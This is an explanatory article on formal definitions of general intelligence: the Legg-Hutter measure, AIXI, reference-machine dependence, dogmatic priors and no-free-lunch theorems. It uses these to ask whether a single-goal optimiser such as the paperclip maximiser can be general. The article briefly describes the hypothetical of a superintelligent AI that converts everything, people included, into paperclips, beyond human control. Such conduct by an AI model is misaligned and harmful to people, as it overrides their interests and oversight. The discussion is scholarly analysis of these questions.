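# Formal definitions of general intelligence and what impossibility claims about generality must fix

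## What is being claimed when goal pursuit and generality are said to conflict?

Most people who work on artificial intelligence use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to do well at many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. An optimiser is a system that has a goal and picks whichever action best serves it. Some writers hold that an optimiser with a single goal could never be generally intelligent. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "general" and "optimiser" mean, and researchers have proposed several conflicting mathematical definitions of generality. People also use much the same words to make at least three different claims.

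The usual test case is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal (a goal it pursues for its own sake) is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003. In the story, the AI usually becomes far more intelligent than people and converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. The story depends on what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

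*On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, an online essay, argues that a machine that maximises paperclips could not be generally intelligent. In its thought experiment, every algorithm that can run on finite hardware controls a robot body in a simulation of the Earth for a long time, and the one with the highest expected number of paperclips is selected. The essay argues that this algorithm would never question or replace its goal, because doing so would reduce the number of paperclips. It would therefore lack doubt and self-reflection, and it would have to either ignore ethics or rate its own programming as highly ethical. A general intelligence applies what it learns in one field to others, so an algorithm that could not do this with its goals would have a blind spot with unknown effects elsewhere. The essay lists other missing traits, including awareness of one's own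 ignorance, the ability to link distant ideas and a view of the big picture. It concludes that the selected algorithm would probably be a collection of specialised skills, such as copying itself and building factories, without general intelligence.

The search selects against half of that list. A machine that connects ideas well and knows what it does not know would presumably make more paperclips on a simulated Earth, so a search for the most paperclips should favour it. The author makes a similar point in the comments, saying that an army of generally intelligent robots usually beats an army of specialised ones because breadth helps in unforeseen ways in a complex environment. But the search does exclude a machine that abandons its paperclip goal when doing so means making fewer paperclips. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on general intelligence including a willingness to revise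 one's final goal, which is disputed. One commenter objected that most people use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for an AI that can solve lots of problems in lots of environments, and that some machines could do that without being able to question their final goals.

The claim is still made, sometimes in stronger terms. Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, calls the paperclip maximiser a logical contradiction. Morari argues that a machine needs an accurate model of the world to reshape it, that an accurate model includes the machine itself and whatever it depends on, and that a machine with such a model cannot be indifferent to those things. Yet Morari also allows that the orthogonality thesis may hold for abstract optimisation over simple objectives. A contradiction in the concept would arise there too, so the argument is really about what physical machines need to cope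 with a complicated world. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, relies more openly on physical limits. He argues that without values to mark out what is relevant, an intelligence faces so many possible outcomes that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function (a formula that gives every outcome a number).

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the best-known argument for AI as a threat to human survival two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If no single-minded optimiser can be general, the second premise is false for the machines described in the first. Müller and Cannon instead accept both premises but think "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first and skill at serving a given goal in the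 second, so the conclusion does not follow. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument works if "intelligence" means skill at serving goals in both premises.

Some writers draw much larger conclusions from this claim. The paperclip essay says that highly intelligent thinking will very probably be ethical, and Morari concludes that failing to build superintelligence is the greater danger. Neither conclusion follows from the claim alone. A machine that revises its goals may settle on ones that are bad for people, as the essay's author concedes in the comments. Müller and Cannon think that AI skilled only at serving goals could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. A proof that no paperclip maximiser can be general would rule out one route to disaster, but not these two.

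### Agents, tasks and scores

Most of the terms needed to state the conflict precisely come from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected informal definitions of intelligence, condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and gave each part of that phrase a mathematical form.

An agent is a rule, also called a policy, that maps everything seen so far to the next action or to probabilities over actions. If *h* is the history of observations, rewards and actions, the agent π assigns probability π(*a* | *h*) to each possible action *a*. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and returns the next observation and a reward. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The definitions don't specify what goes on inside, so a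 learning program counts as an agent, and so does a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the scheme with a coin game. In each round, the player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if right and nothing if wrong. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. A player who always guesses "one" therefore has an expected score of 0.5 per round, and one who always guesses "two" has 0.25. The expected score is an average over all the randomness in both the coins and the player's guesses.

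*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task as a pair (*E*, *U*), where *E* is an environment and *U* is a scoring rule that gives a number to a whole episode, from the first observation to the last. One environment can therefore serve for several tasks. The same two coins could be used in a game of guessing right or a game of guessing wrong, depending on *U*. Legg and Hutter put the reward inside the environment, so for them these would be two environments. Majumdar's definition is more useful for the question of goals because it separates what the world does from what the evaluator wants.

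It also allows us to distinguish the scored goal, by which the evaluator marks the agent in a given task, from the private goal, which the agent itself pursues. Arguments about paperclips tend not to separate the two clearly. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent but decided against it because this would limit each agent to just one. Instead, they sent the agent a reward signal and treated its goal as getting as much reward as possible. That goal is fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broader one, since the environment determines what earns the reward. They compare this to animal training, where the animal always wants treats and the trainer chooses the trick.

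But the definition of an agent does not require it to care about reward. A player in the coin game that always says "two" because it likes saying it is also an agent, and with fair coins it scores 0.25. We cannot tell from the score alone whether the player is bad at guessing or is pursuing a different goal. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser might fail a medical exam because it cannot do medicine, or because passing would bring it no paperclips. If passing did bring paperclips, it might do very well.

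A fixed-goal optimiser maximises one private goal and keeps that goal whatever task it is given. The paperclip maximiser is meant to be an example. A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal as an input and acts to achieve it, so its behaviour changes when the input does.

### Incompatibility, trade-off and uncertifiability

The strongest of the three claims is incompatibility, which holds that no optimiser is general. It treats generality as something a system has or lacks, so it needs a definition with a threshold, and a single optimiser above that threshold would refute it. The claim can also be true for a reason that has nothing to do with goals. If "general" means able to solve every problem, then no optimiser is general, but neither is anything else that runs on a computer, because, as Majumdar points out, an unrestricted class of tasks includes problems that no algorithm can solve.

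A weaker claim is that there is a trade-off, so that optimisers are less general than they could be. This claim needs a measure of generality that comes in degrees and a more general agent with the same resources for comparison. A trade-off can hold without incompatibility. If an optimiser can do 95 per cent of the jobs people do and a rival of the same size can do 99 per cent, the optimiser's single-mindedness makes it less general, but it is still very general by most standards. The difference matters greatly for AI risk, because incompatibility would rule out the paperclip scenario, whereas a trade-off might only make the machine somewhat less formidable.

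*On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* claims an impossibility in its title, but its summary says only that a general intelligence without all those traits is very hard to imagine. In the comments, the author describes a trade-off instead, saying that the goal limits the level of intelligence and that the specialised army would generally lose. Supporting that claim requires evidence about which robots win, which a list of traits that belong to the concept of intelligence does not provide. One commenter replied that the best possible war-winning AI would presumably have no need to question its goal of winning. That is a fair reply to the trade-off, but it does not address the author's wish to reserve the word "general" for minds that do question their goals.

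Uncertifiability is the claim that nobody can verify that a system is general. Majumdar offers a theorem that, for any fixed definition of generality, no computer program can take the description of any agent and always answer correctly whether that agent meets the definition. The proof relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given nontrivial behavioral property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Majumdar therefore has to assume from the start that at least one agent is general. Even if the proof is sound, it cannot show that general agents do not exist, and it applies in the same way to agents with fixed goals, flexible goals or none.

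People sometimes confuse the claim that generality conflicts with goal pursuit with the claim that it conflicts with verifying safety. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the second claim. It argues that safety certifiability and genuine generality cannot be "jointly maximised", and gives Rice's theorem as one of the reasons. Rice's theorem does not establish the trade-off this phrase suggests, in which more of one always means less of the other. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it does not rule out a proof that a particular program, even a very capable one, behaves well. The paper's claim also does not depend on how strongly an optimiser pursues its goal.

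*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys several dozen such results and sorts them by mechanism, putting unverifiability and trade-offs in separate classes. Unverifiability falls under the limits of deduction, which restrict what anyone can establish with certainty. Trade-offs arise when several criteria cannot all be at their best at once. The division is sensible, and it means that proving unverifiability does not support a claim about a trade-off, or vice versa. Uncertifiability is also no reassurance about paperclip maximisers, because if no method can always tell whether a system is general, none can always tell that a system falls short of generality.

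### The two-lamp world

A toy example with two lamps, A and B, and two switches, left and right, makes it easier to compare definitions of generality. At each step the agent presses one switch, and exactly one lamp is on. If the wiring is straight, the left switch lights lamp A and the right switch lights lamp B. If the wiring is crossed, it is the other way round. The agent does not know the wiring at the start, but the first press reveals it. An episode lasts 10 steps.

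Throughout the episode, a display shows the agent which lamp is the target. The score is the share of the 10 steps on which the target lamp is on. Two targets and two wirings make four tasks: A-straight, A-crossed, B-straight and B-crossed.

Three agents play. F is a fixed-goal optimiser that always tries to light lamp A. It can see the display but ignores it. G is a goal-conditioned agent that tries to light whichever lamp the display shows. Both first press the switch that would be correct if the wiring were straight, and change to the other if the wrong lamp comes on. R presses a switch at random at every step, with equal probability for each.

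When the target is A, F and G behave identically. With straight wiring, their first press lights lamp A, so they keep pressing that switch and score 1.0. With crossed wiring, their first press lights lamp B, so they change switches and get the remaining nine steps right, scoring 0.9. When the target is B, G does the same with the lamps exchanged. F still tries to light lamp A, so it scores 0 with straight wiring and 0.1 with crossed wiring, where its mistaken first press happens to light lamp B. R's expected score is 0.5 in every case, though its score in any single episode may be higher or lower.

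| Agent | A-straight | A-crossed | B-straight | B-crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (always wants lamp A) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| G (pursues the target shown) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| R (presses at random) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

F and G are both optimisers, because at every step each makes a best possible press for its goal, given what it has seen. Measured by its private goal, the share of steps with lamp A on, F gets 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, the same four scores that G gets by the scored goal. R optimises nothing, but by the scored goal it outperforms F on both tasks where the target is lamp B.

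## How does the Legg-Hutter measure put success in all computable environments into one number?

Each agent in the two-lamp world has four scores, and to compare agents we need a rule for combining those scores. The choice of rule is not obvious even here, since F beats R on two tasks and loses on the other two. Legg and Hutter wanted a rule that would cover all of the infinitely many environments a computer could simulate. They called the resulting number universal intelligence.

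### Building the formula

The value of a policy in one environment is its expected total reward. An interaction may go on forever, so the total is usually kept finite by discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with time. This requires choosing how fast the factor shrinks. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a steady reward of 0.9 per step with one that averages 0.2 while exploring for 80 steps and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 steps the explorer is ahead by 936 to 900. The explorer therefore gets the higher value only if the discount is gentle enough.

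To avoid that choice, they admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. How much early and late rewards count is then part of each environment's own rules. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards, the value of policy π in environment μ is

V(π, μ) = expected value of (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …) ≤ 1

The two-lamp world meets the condition if each step with the target lamp on gives a reward of 0.1. Environments must also be computable, meaning that a program can compute the probability of each possible observation and reward. They can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can compute the odds of a fair coin toss, even though no program can predict the result.

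The next step is to average over environments, giving some more weight than others. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would add up to infinity if they were positive and to zero if they were zero.

Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Expecting a simple pattern to continue can still be a mistake. In another of their examples, a questioner points to a row of $10 notes one by one and hands over each note if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says "yes", but this time the questioner pulls out a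 gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "no" and survived. The measure is meant to reward noticing the pattern, so it has to give more weight to environments in which simple patterns continue.

The measure also has to express simplicity as a number. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer print it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while most irregular strings can't be printed by a program much shorter than themselves. The chosen computer, called the reference machine, is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. Since all computable environments can be put in a numbered list, the complexity of an environment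 is the complexity of its number in the list.

An environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024. The weights together add up to no more than 1. Universal intelligence, written Υ, is the weighted sum of the values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. A complex environment can be trivially easy if it pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and a short program can set a very hard problem, such as factoring large numbers. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to an agent's hypotheses about how its world works, and those hypotheses describe the whole environment, including any parts that a good strategy can ignore.

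The measure gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, does extremely well in one fairly complex environment with a small weight and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. They also reply to the objection that a "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Such theorems show that all methods do equally well when averaged uniformly over all problems, and the measure does not average uniformly. The reply is correct, but it means that any difference between agents depends on the weights.

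### AIXI and the two-lamp agents

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with the environment's weight as its initial probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then calculates the expected future reward of every possible plan across the environments that are still possible, and takes the first action of the best plan.

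AIXI's top score follows almost directly from this definition. Suppose an environment is drawn at random according to the weights, and an agent has to act without being told which one it is in. The agent's expected reward is exactly its universal intelligence, an identity that Leike and Hutter (2015) build on in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI is by definition the agent that maximizes this expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that no agent earns a higher weighted average than AIXI, though AIXI does not earn the most in every environment.

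No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every string. But a computable agent can get as close as we like to AIXI's score when distant rewards count for little. Leike and Hutter prove this with a look-up table that stores what AIXI would do for a finite number of initial steps.

The two-lamp world is small enough to score in full. We can use illustrative complexities of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits for its four tasks in place of the real ones, which gives weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

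| Task | Weight | Weight with lamps exchanged | F | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-straight | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A-crossed | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B-straight | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B-crossed | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Score, original weights** | | | **0.7375** | **0.9625** | **0.5** |
| **Score, lamps exchanged** | | | **0.2625** | **0.9625** | **0.5** |

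With the original weights, F scores 0.5 + 0.225 + 0 + 0.0125 = 0.7375, well above random pressing. G scores 0.9625, the highest score any agent could get, and does what AIXI would do in this small world. G's first press is the best one because straight wiring is at least as likely as crossed, whichever target the display shows.

### Changing the reference machine

Lamp A is no simpler than lamp B. A programming language with a shorter name for A than for B would favour the A tasks, and a language with the names swapped would favour the B tasks. Swapping the lamps in the weighting lowers F's score from 0.7375 to 0.2625, far below R's. G and R do equally well with either target, so their scores stay the same. F is as good at lighting lamp A as before, but fewer of the heavily weighted tasks now have lamp A as the target.

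Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They thought the invariance theorem offered some protection, since it states that an object's complexity differs between two universal machines by at most a fixed number of bits. This is because one machine can run any program written for the other if it first loads a translator, so the shortest program grows by at most the translator's length.

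But a fixed number of bits can still reverse a ranking. In the lamp example, the complexities change from 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits to 3, 3, 1 and 2. None changes by more than two bits, so the theorem holds with a constant of 2, but F and R still swap places in the ranking. A difference of *c* bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2^*c*, so a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

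The theorem is much more useful in prediction. Solomonoff induction, which uses the same kind of weights to predict the next symbol in a sequence, makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate. Switching to another machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes, which matter less as the sequence gets longer. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual view in the field, that the choice of machine is largely insignificant because the theorems hold for all of them. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on one machine's weights and tested on another's, and finds that the guarantee on its average error has the same form. The constants in that guarantee still grow exponentially with the length of the translator.

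A predictor sees the correct answer after every guess, but an agent sees only what follows from the action it took, and some actions are irreversible. Leike and Hutter use this difference to show that AIXI has no invariance theorem.

### The dogmatic prior

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with. For AIXI, these are the weights given by the reference machine. Leike and Hutter's main construction is a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy because the prior gives a low expected reward for abandoning it.

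In the lamp example, suppose an agent suspects that there is a fuse. Under this hypothesis, the lamps work normally as long as the agent alternates left, right, left, right, but the first press out of order blows the fuse and the agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The agent gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and the ordinary two-lamp world 0.1. In fact there is no fuse, and the left switch lights the target lamp.

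After the first press, the agent knows that the left switch gives the reward. Pressing it for the remaining nine steps would earn another 0.9 if there is no fuse and nothing if there is, so the expected gain is 0.09. Alternating would earn at least 0.4 in either case, so the agent alternates. While it does, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so it never learns that there is no fuse. At the tenth step, alternating would earn nothing, so the agent presses left instead. It finishes with 0.6, while G would score at least 0.9.

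The general proof works the same way. It starts with any computable policy π and any ordinary set of weights, then adds an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The new environment and the ordinary mixture get weights in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small. The two behave identically while the agent follows π, so the ratio doesn't change during that time. Departing from π can earn reward only if the ordinary mixture is correct, which has probability ε/(1 + ε). Since total reward is at most 1, the expected reward from departing is less than ε. Following π is therefore the only optimal action whenever its expected future reward exceeds ε.

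This is still a legitimate universal prior, since every computable environment keeps a positive weight, but it can make AIXI do very badly on tasks that ought to be easy. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict a sequence of bits, and the imposed policy gets every third bit right. AIXI then also gets a third of them right, fewer than the half expected from tossing a coin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever coming to act optimally, and gives the dogmatic prior as its example.

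### Who is intelligent under which machine?

Leike and Hutter show, under the heading "Some AIXIs are Stupid", that AIXI can score close to the minimum intelligence if we keep the measure fixed and build AIXI with a different reference machine. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum, since a look-up table can store the worst possible opening moves as easily as the best. If we choose AIXI's reference machine to make that policy the dogma, AIXI also scores close to the minimum.

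We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. In some environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, and every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 1 − ε.

Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some machine. If we measure intelligence with the dogmatic prior for that policy, the AIXI that uses the same prior has the maximum score by definition. This AIXI behaves almost exactly like the policy, so the policy must score almost as high. Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents that maximize reward over only a fixed number of steps. Under this prior, actions don't affect expected reward, so every policy gets the maximum score.

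Pareto optimality compares policies without weighting environments, so it needs no reference machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the two-lamp world, G does at least as well as F on all four tasks and better on two, so F is not Pareto optimal. But the set of all computable environments also contains a lamp world with a misleading display, which shows B when lighting lamp A earns the reward. F does better than G there, so G no longer does at least as well as F in every environment.

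Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. If another policy is supposed to be better than a policy π, there must be a first point at which the two act differently. Some environment replays events up to that point, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as π does and nothing to any other. The other policy gets less reward than π there, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere. Since this holds for every π, we learn nothing about an agent from knowing that it is Pareto optimal. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the proof to policies that choose at random.

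The same device can reverse rankings. If two deterministic agents ever act differently in a situation that both can reach, one environment rewards only the first agent's choice and another rewards only the second's. Putting nearly all the weight on one of these environments gives the higher intelligence score to the agent it rewards. *Realism about the external world* recommends relying on the predictions that hold for every universal machine. Applied to intelligence scores, that rule would leave us unable to rank any two such agents.

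### Can the choice of machine be defended?

A natural response to these proofs is to rule out the contrived machines they use. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expected highly intelligent agents to score about the same under any simple machine, and they reported that the ranking of their simple example agents depended little on which natural machine was used. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, for any environment, a machine can be chosen that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment, and it considers picking the machine with the fewest internal states. This rule would stop people from designing a machine to suit their favourite agent, but it would not show that the smallest machine gives the right weights for measuring intelligence.

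Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine mathematically in 2010. He let universal machines simulate one another, made simulations with shorter translators more probable, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no such distribution exists. Averaging over machines does not remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that mixing the priors of all universal machines gives the same class of priors as using single machines. It concludes that if some group of machines is especially good for induction, that group cannot allow arbitrary weights, which narrows the search for a natural machine but does not identify one.

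Another proposal is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic prior's machine can run the standard machine's programs with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, so an ε of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the imposed policy, which is long for an elaborate policy but very short for "do nothing". A limit on translator length would therefore exclude elaborate dogmas but allow some of the crudest, unless it was very strict. The test would also require someone to choose the standard machine.

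*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a practical test based on the measure. The test generates random programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, extended with an instruction for randomness, and uses each program as an environment. Longer programs are less likely to be generated, so a plain average over the sample approximates the weighted sum. Because no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, the test discards programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps in a turn. About 90 per cent of programs stayed within this limit.

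They tested an agent that acts at random, one that tracks the average reward of each action, several standard learning algorithms and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. Most tests used 10,000 sampled environments. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order, from the random agent at the bottom to MC-AIXI at the top. MC-AIXI did relatively worse in shorter episodes because it learns slowly, but the order of the other agents stayed the same. The results changed little when they varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape, swapped the order of observation and reward, or allowed more computing time.

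This is reasonable evidence that an ordinary-looking machine gives sensible rankings of ordinary learning algorithms. It is weak evidence about other machines, since all the variations were on BF. Legg and Veness acknowledge this, though they take some hope from BF being the first and only machine they tried. They also suggest that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists, and that one resembling Prolog, a language built around logical rules, would favour agents that are good at logic.

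The test runs each environment twice, once with the sign of every reward reversed, so that random action scores zero. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way both times, so its gains and losses cancel out on average. In the lamp world, the equivalent is giving each A task the same weight as the matching B task, which gives F a score of 0.5, the same as R. This removes the arbitrary advantage F had under the first set of weights. It also means that F gets no credit for its skill at lighting lamp A, which matters for whether the measure can express a clash between optimisation and generality.

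Even with a sensible machine, the weights are concentrated on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine an agent's score almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The exact threshold must depend on the machine, and in the BF test a significant share of the weight fell on programs of 20 symbols or more. But the weights have a finite sum, so on any machine a finite set of environments carries nearly all the weight. An agent could therefore fail in all but finitely many computable environments and still score close to the maximum.

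According to *From AGI to ASI*, the main obstacle is instead that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. The paper cites, as a reason for optimism, approximations that should in principle improve with more computing power and data. More computing power would give a better estimate of the score under a given machine, but it would not help us choose the machine. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence until someone finds a new argument for its optimality, and turns instead to asymptotic optimality. An agent meets this criterion if it eventually learns to act optimally in each environment, and the criterion needs no weights.

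### Should simple worlds count for more?

Choosing a machine would determine which environments count as simple, but would not justify giving simple ones more weight. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" too vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They say that machine learning has good arguments for preferring simple models, but that these arguments concern the computation required and how well predictions carry over to new data, and do not depend on the truth being simple.

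Legg and Hutter's choice of weights is still partly justified despite this criticism. If infinitely many environments have weights with a finite sum, those weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity rises, because only finitely many environments lie below any given level of complexity. Some preference for simplicity is therefore unavoidable. But this doesn't justify halving the weight with each extra bit of complexity, and it allows any order among the first billion environments. Those environments decide most scores in practice, so the criticism still applies to them.

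Dominitz and Manski prefer ordinary decision theory. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world and discards any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Several actions usually remain, and Dominitz and Manski hold that there are reasonable ways to choose among them but no single best way. Leike and Hutter's result on Pareto optimality shows that this step eliminates no policies when the list includes all computable environments. Someone therefore has to justify a shorter list, which also means judging which worlds to take seriously, but at least makes that judgement explicit.

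Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects to the idea that software has an intelligence of its own. A program does nothing until hardware runs it, and whether the resulting behaviour succeeds depends on the environment, which includes the people judging it. The same program can therefore fail if the hardware or environment changes. Bennett calls ignoring this "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, and argues that complexity is a property of how something is written and need not be related to what it does.

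The point about hardware is less damaging to Legg and Hutter than it sounds, because their agent is a rule linking inputs to outputs, so a program together with its computer and robot body can count as one agent. The point about complexity is harder to answer, because the measure weights environments by the length of their descriptions in a chosen language. This is the reference machine problem again, and Bennett cites Leike and Hutter's results in support.

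His alternative treats software, hardware and environment as one system, and counts system X as more adaptable than system Y if X completes every task Y does and at least one more. If completing a task means scoring at least 0.9, G is more adaptable than F in the two-lamp world, and no choice of weights can change that. But the comparison cannot rank two systems if each completes a task that the other cannot. Adding the lamp world with the misleading display makes F and G incomparable, so the result depends on which tasks are included.

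## When does covering many tasks make an agent general?

Legg and Hutter included every computable environment and let a reference machine determine the weights. A simpler approach is to choose the tasks and their weights explicitly, and call an agent general if it does well on enough of them. Most everyday definitions of AGI take this approach, though many leave out some of the details.

### Averages and thresholds

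A complete definition needs four parts. The task family is the set of tasks the agent could face, and the distribution gives each task a probability. The scoring rule rates the agent's performance, here from 0 to 1. The resource budget limits what the agent can use, such as computing time, memory, practice or the number of steps in an episode.

Let μ(τ) be the probability of task τ, and S(τ) the agent's expected score on it within the budget. The two main ways to combine the scores are

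average score = Σ μ(τ) · S(τ), summed over every task τ

coverage = the total probability of the tasks on which S(τ) ≥ θ

where θ is a pass mark. Universal intelligence is a weighted total of the first kind.

Two agents can have the same average score but differ in how many tasks they can do. Suppose an office receives equal amounts of French and German to translate. One translator gets half the sentences right in every document, and another translates French perfectly but knows no German. Both average 50 per cent, but the second can do half the office's work and the first can do none of it.

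F and R differ in much the same way. The results below assume that the four tasks in the two-lamp world are equally likely.

| Measure | F (always wants lamp A) | G (pursues the target shown) | R (presses at random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Tasks scored at 0.5 or more | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Tasks scored at 0.8 or more | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Tasks scored at 0.95 or more | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

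F and R have the same average score. With a pass mark of 0.8, F covers more tasks than R, but with a pass mark of 0.5, R covers every task and F covers only half. Which agent is more general therefore depends on the pass mark, and nothing in the lamp world determines where to set it.

G's advantage over R also depends on the budget, because G needs more than one press to use what it learns about the wiring. If an episode lasted only one step, whichever switch an agent pressed for a given target would be right under one wiring and wrong under the other, so every possible agent would average 0.5.

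### The no-free-lunch theorem

The one-step lamp world is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which came up earlier as an objection to universal intelligence. For example, three points that are each labelled yes or no have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. If we see that the first two points are both "yes", only yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no fit, and they disagree about the third point. If all eight labellings are equally likely at the start, any method of guessing the third label is right half the time.

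*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by counting. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and we have seen the correct output for *m* inputs. Then *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit what we have seen. For any unseen input, exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of these functions, or 1/*k* of them, give each possible output. We have therefore learned nothing about the correct outputs for unseen inputs.

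In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we learn that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. About 15 quintillion functions fit the data and send 0 to 0, but just as many fit the data and send 0 to 9. One of the latter gives the remainder when *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) is divided by 19. Although this function looks contrived, we need some reason beyond the data to prefer the simpler one that sends every number to itself.

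Ebtekar and colleagues use the same counting argument to show that the past success of simple rules is not, by itself, a reason to expect them to keep working. If every sequence of learning problems is equally likely, solving the first hundred gives us no information about the next. In their toy model of evolution, each creature is born with a fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. After three days, all the survivors have the first three answers right. But if the original population contained every function in equal numbers, the survival rate on the fourth day is still only one in 19.

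All of this depends on the equal weights. In the two-lamp world, the equivalent would be to rewire the switches at random before every press. A 10-step episode would then have 1,024 equally likely sequences of wirings, and every agent would average 0.5. The ordinary version allows only two of those sequences, straight throughout and crossed throughout, and this restriction lets G average 0.95.

### Does the theorem rule out general intelligence?

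Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that general intelligence is a poor target for AI research. They take the no-free-lunch theorem, one of their main reasons, to show that no single algorithm works best for every problem, so a definition that includes anything computable is not feasible. They also argue that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a great chess player by human standards but a poor one compared with a computer. Instead of AGI, they propose aiming for a system that can quickly learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

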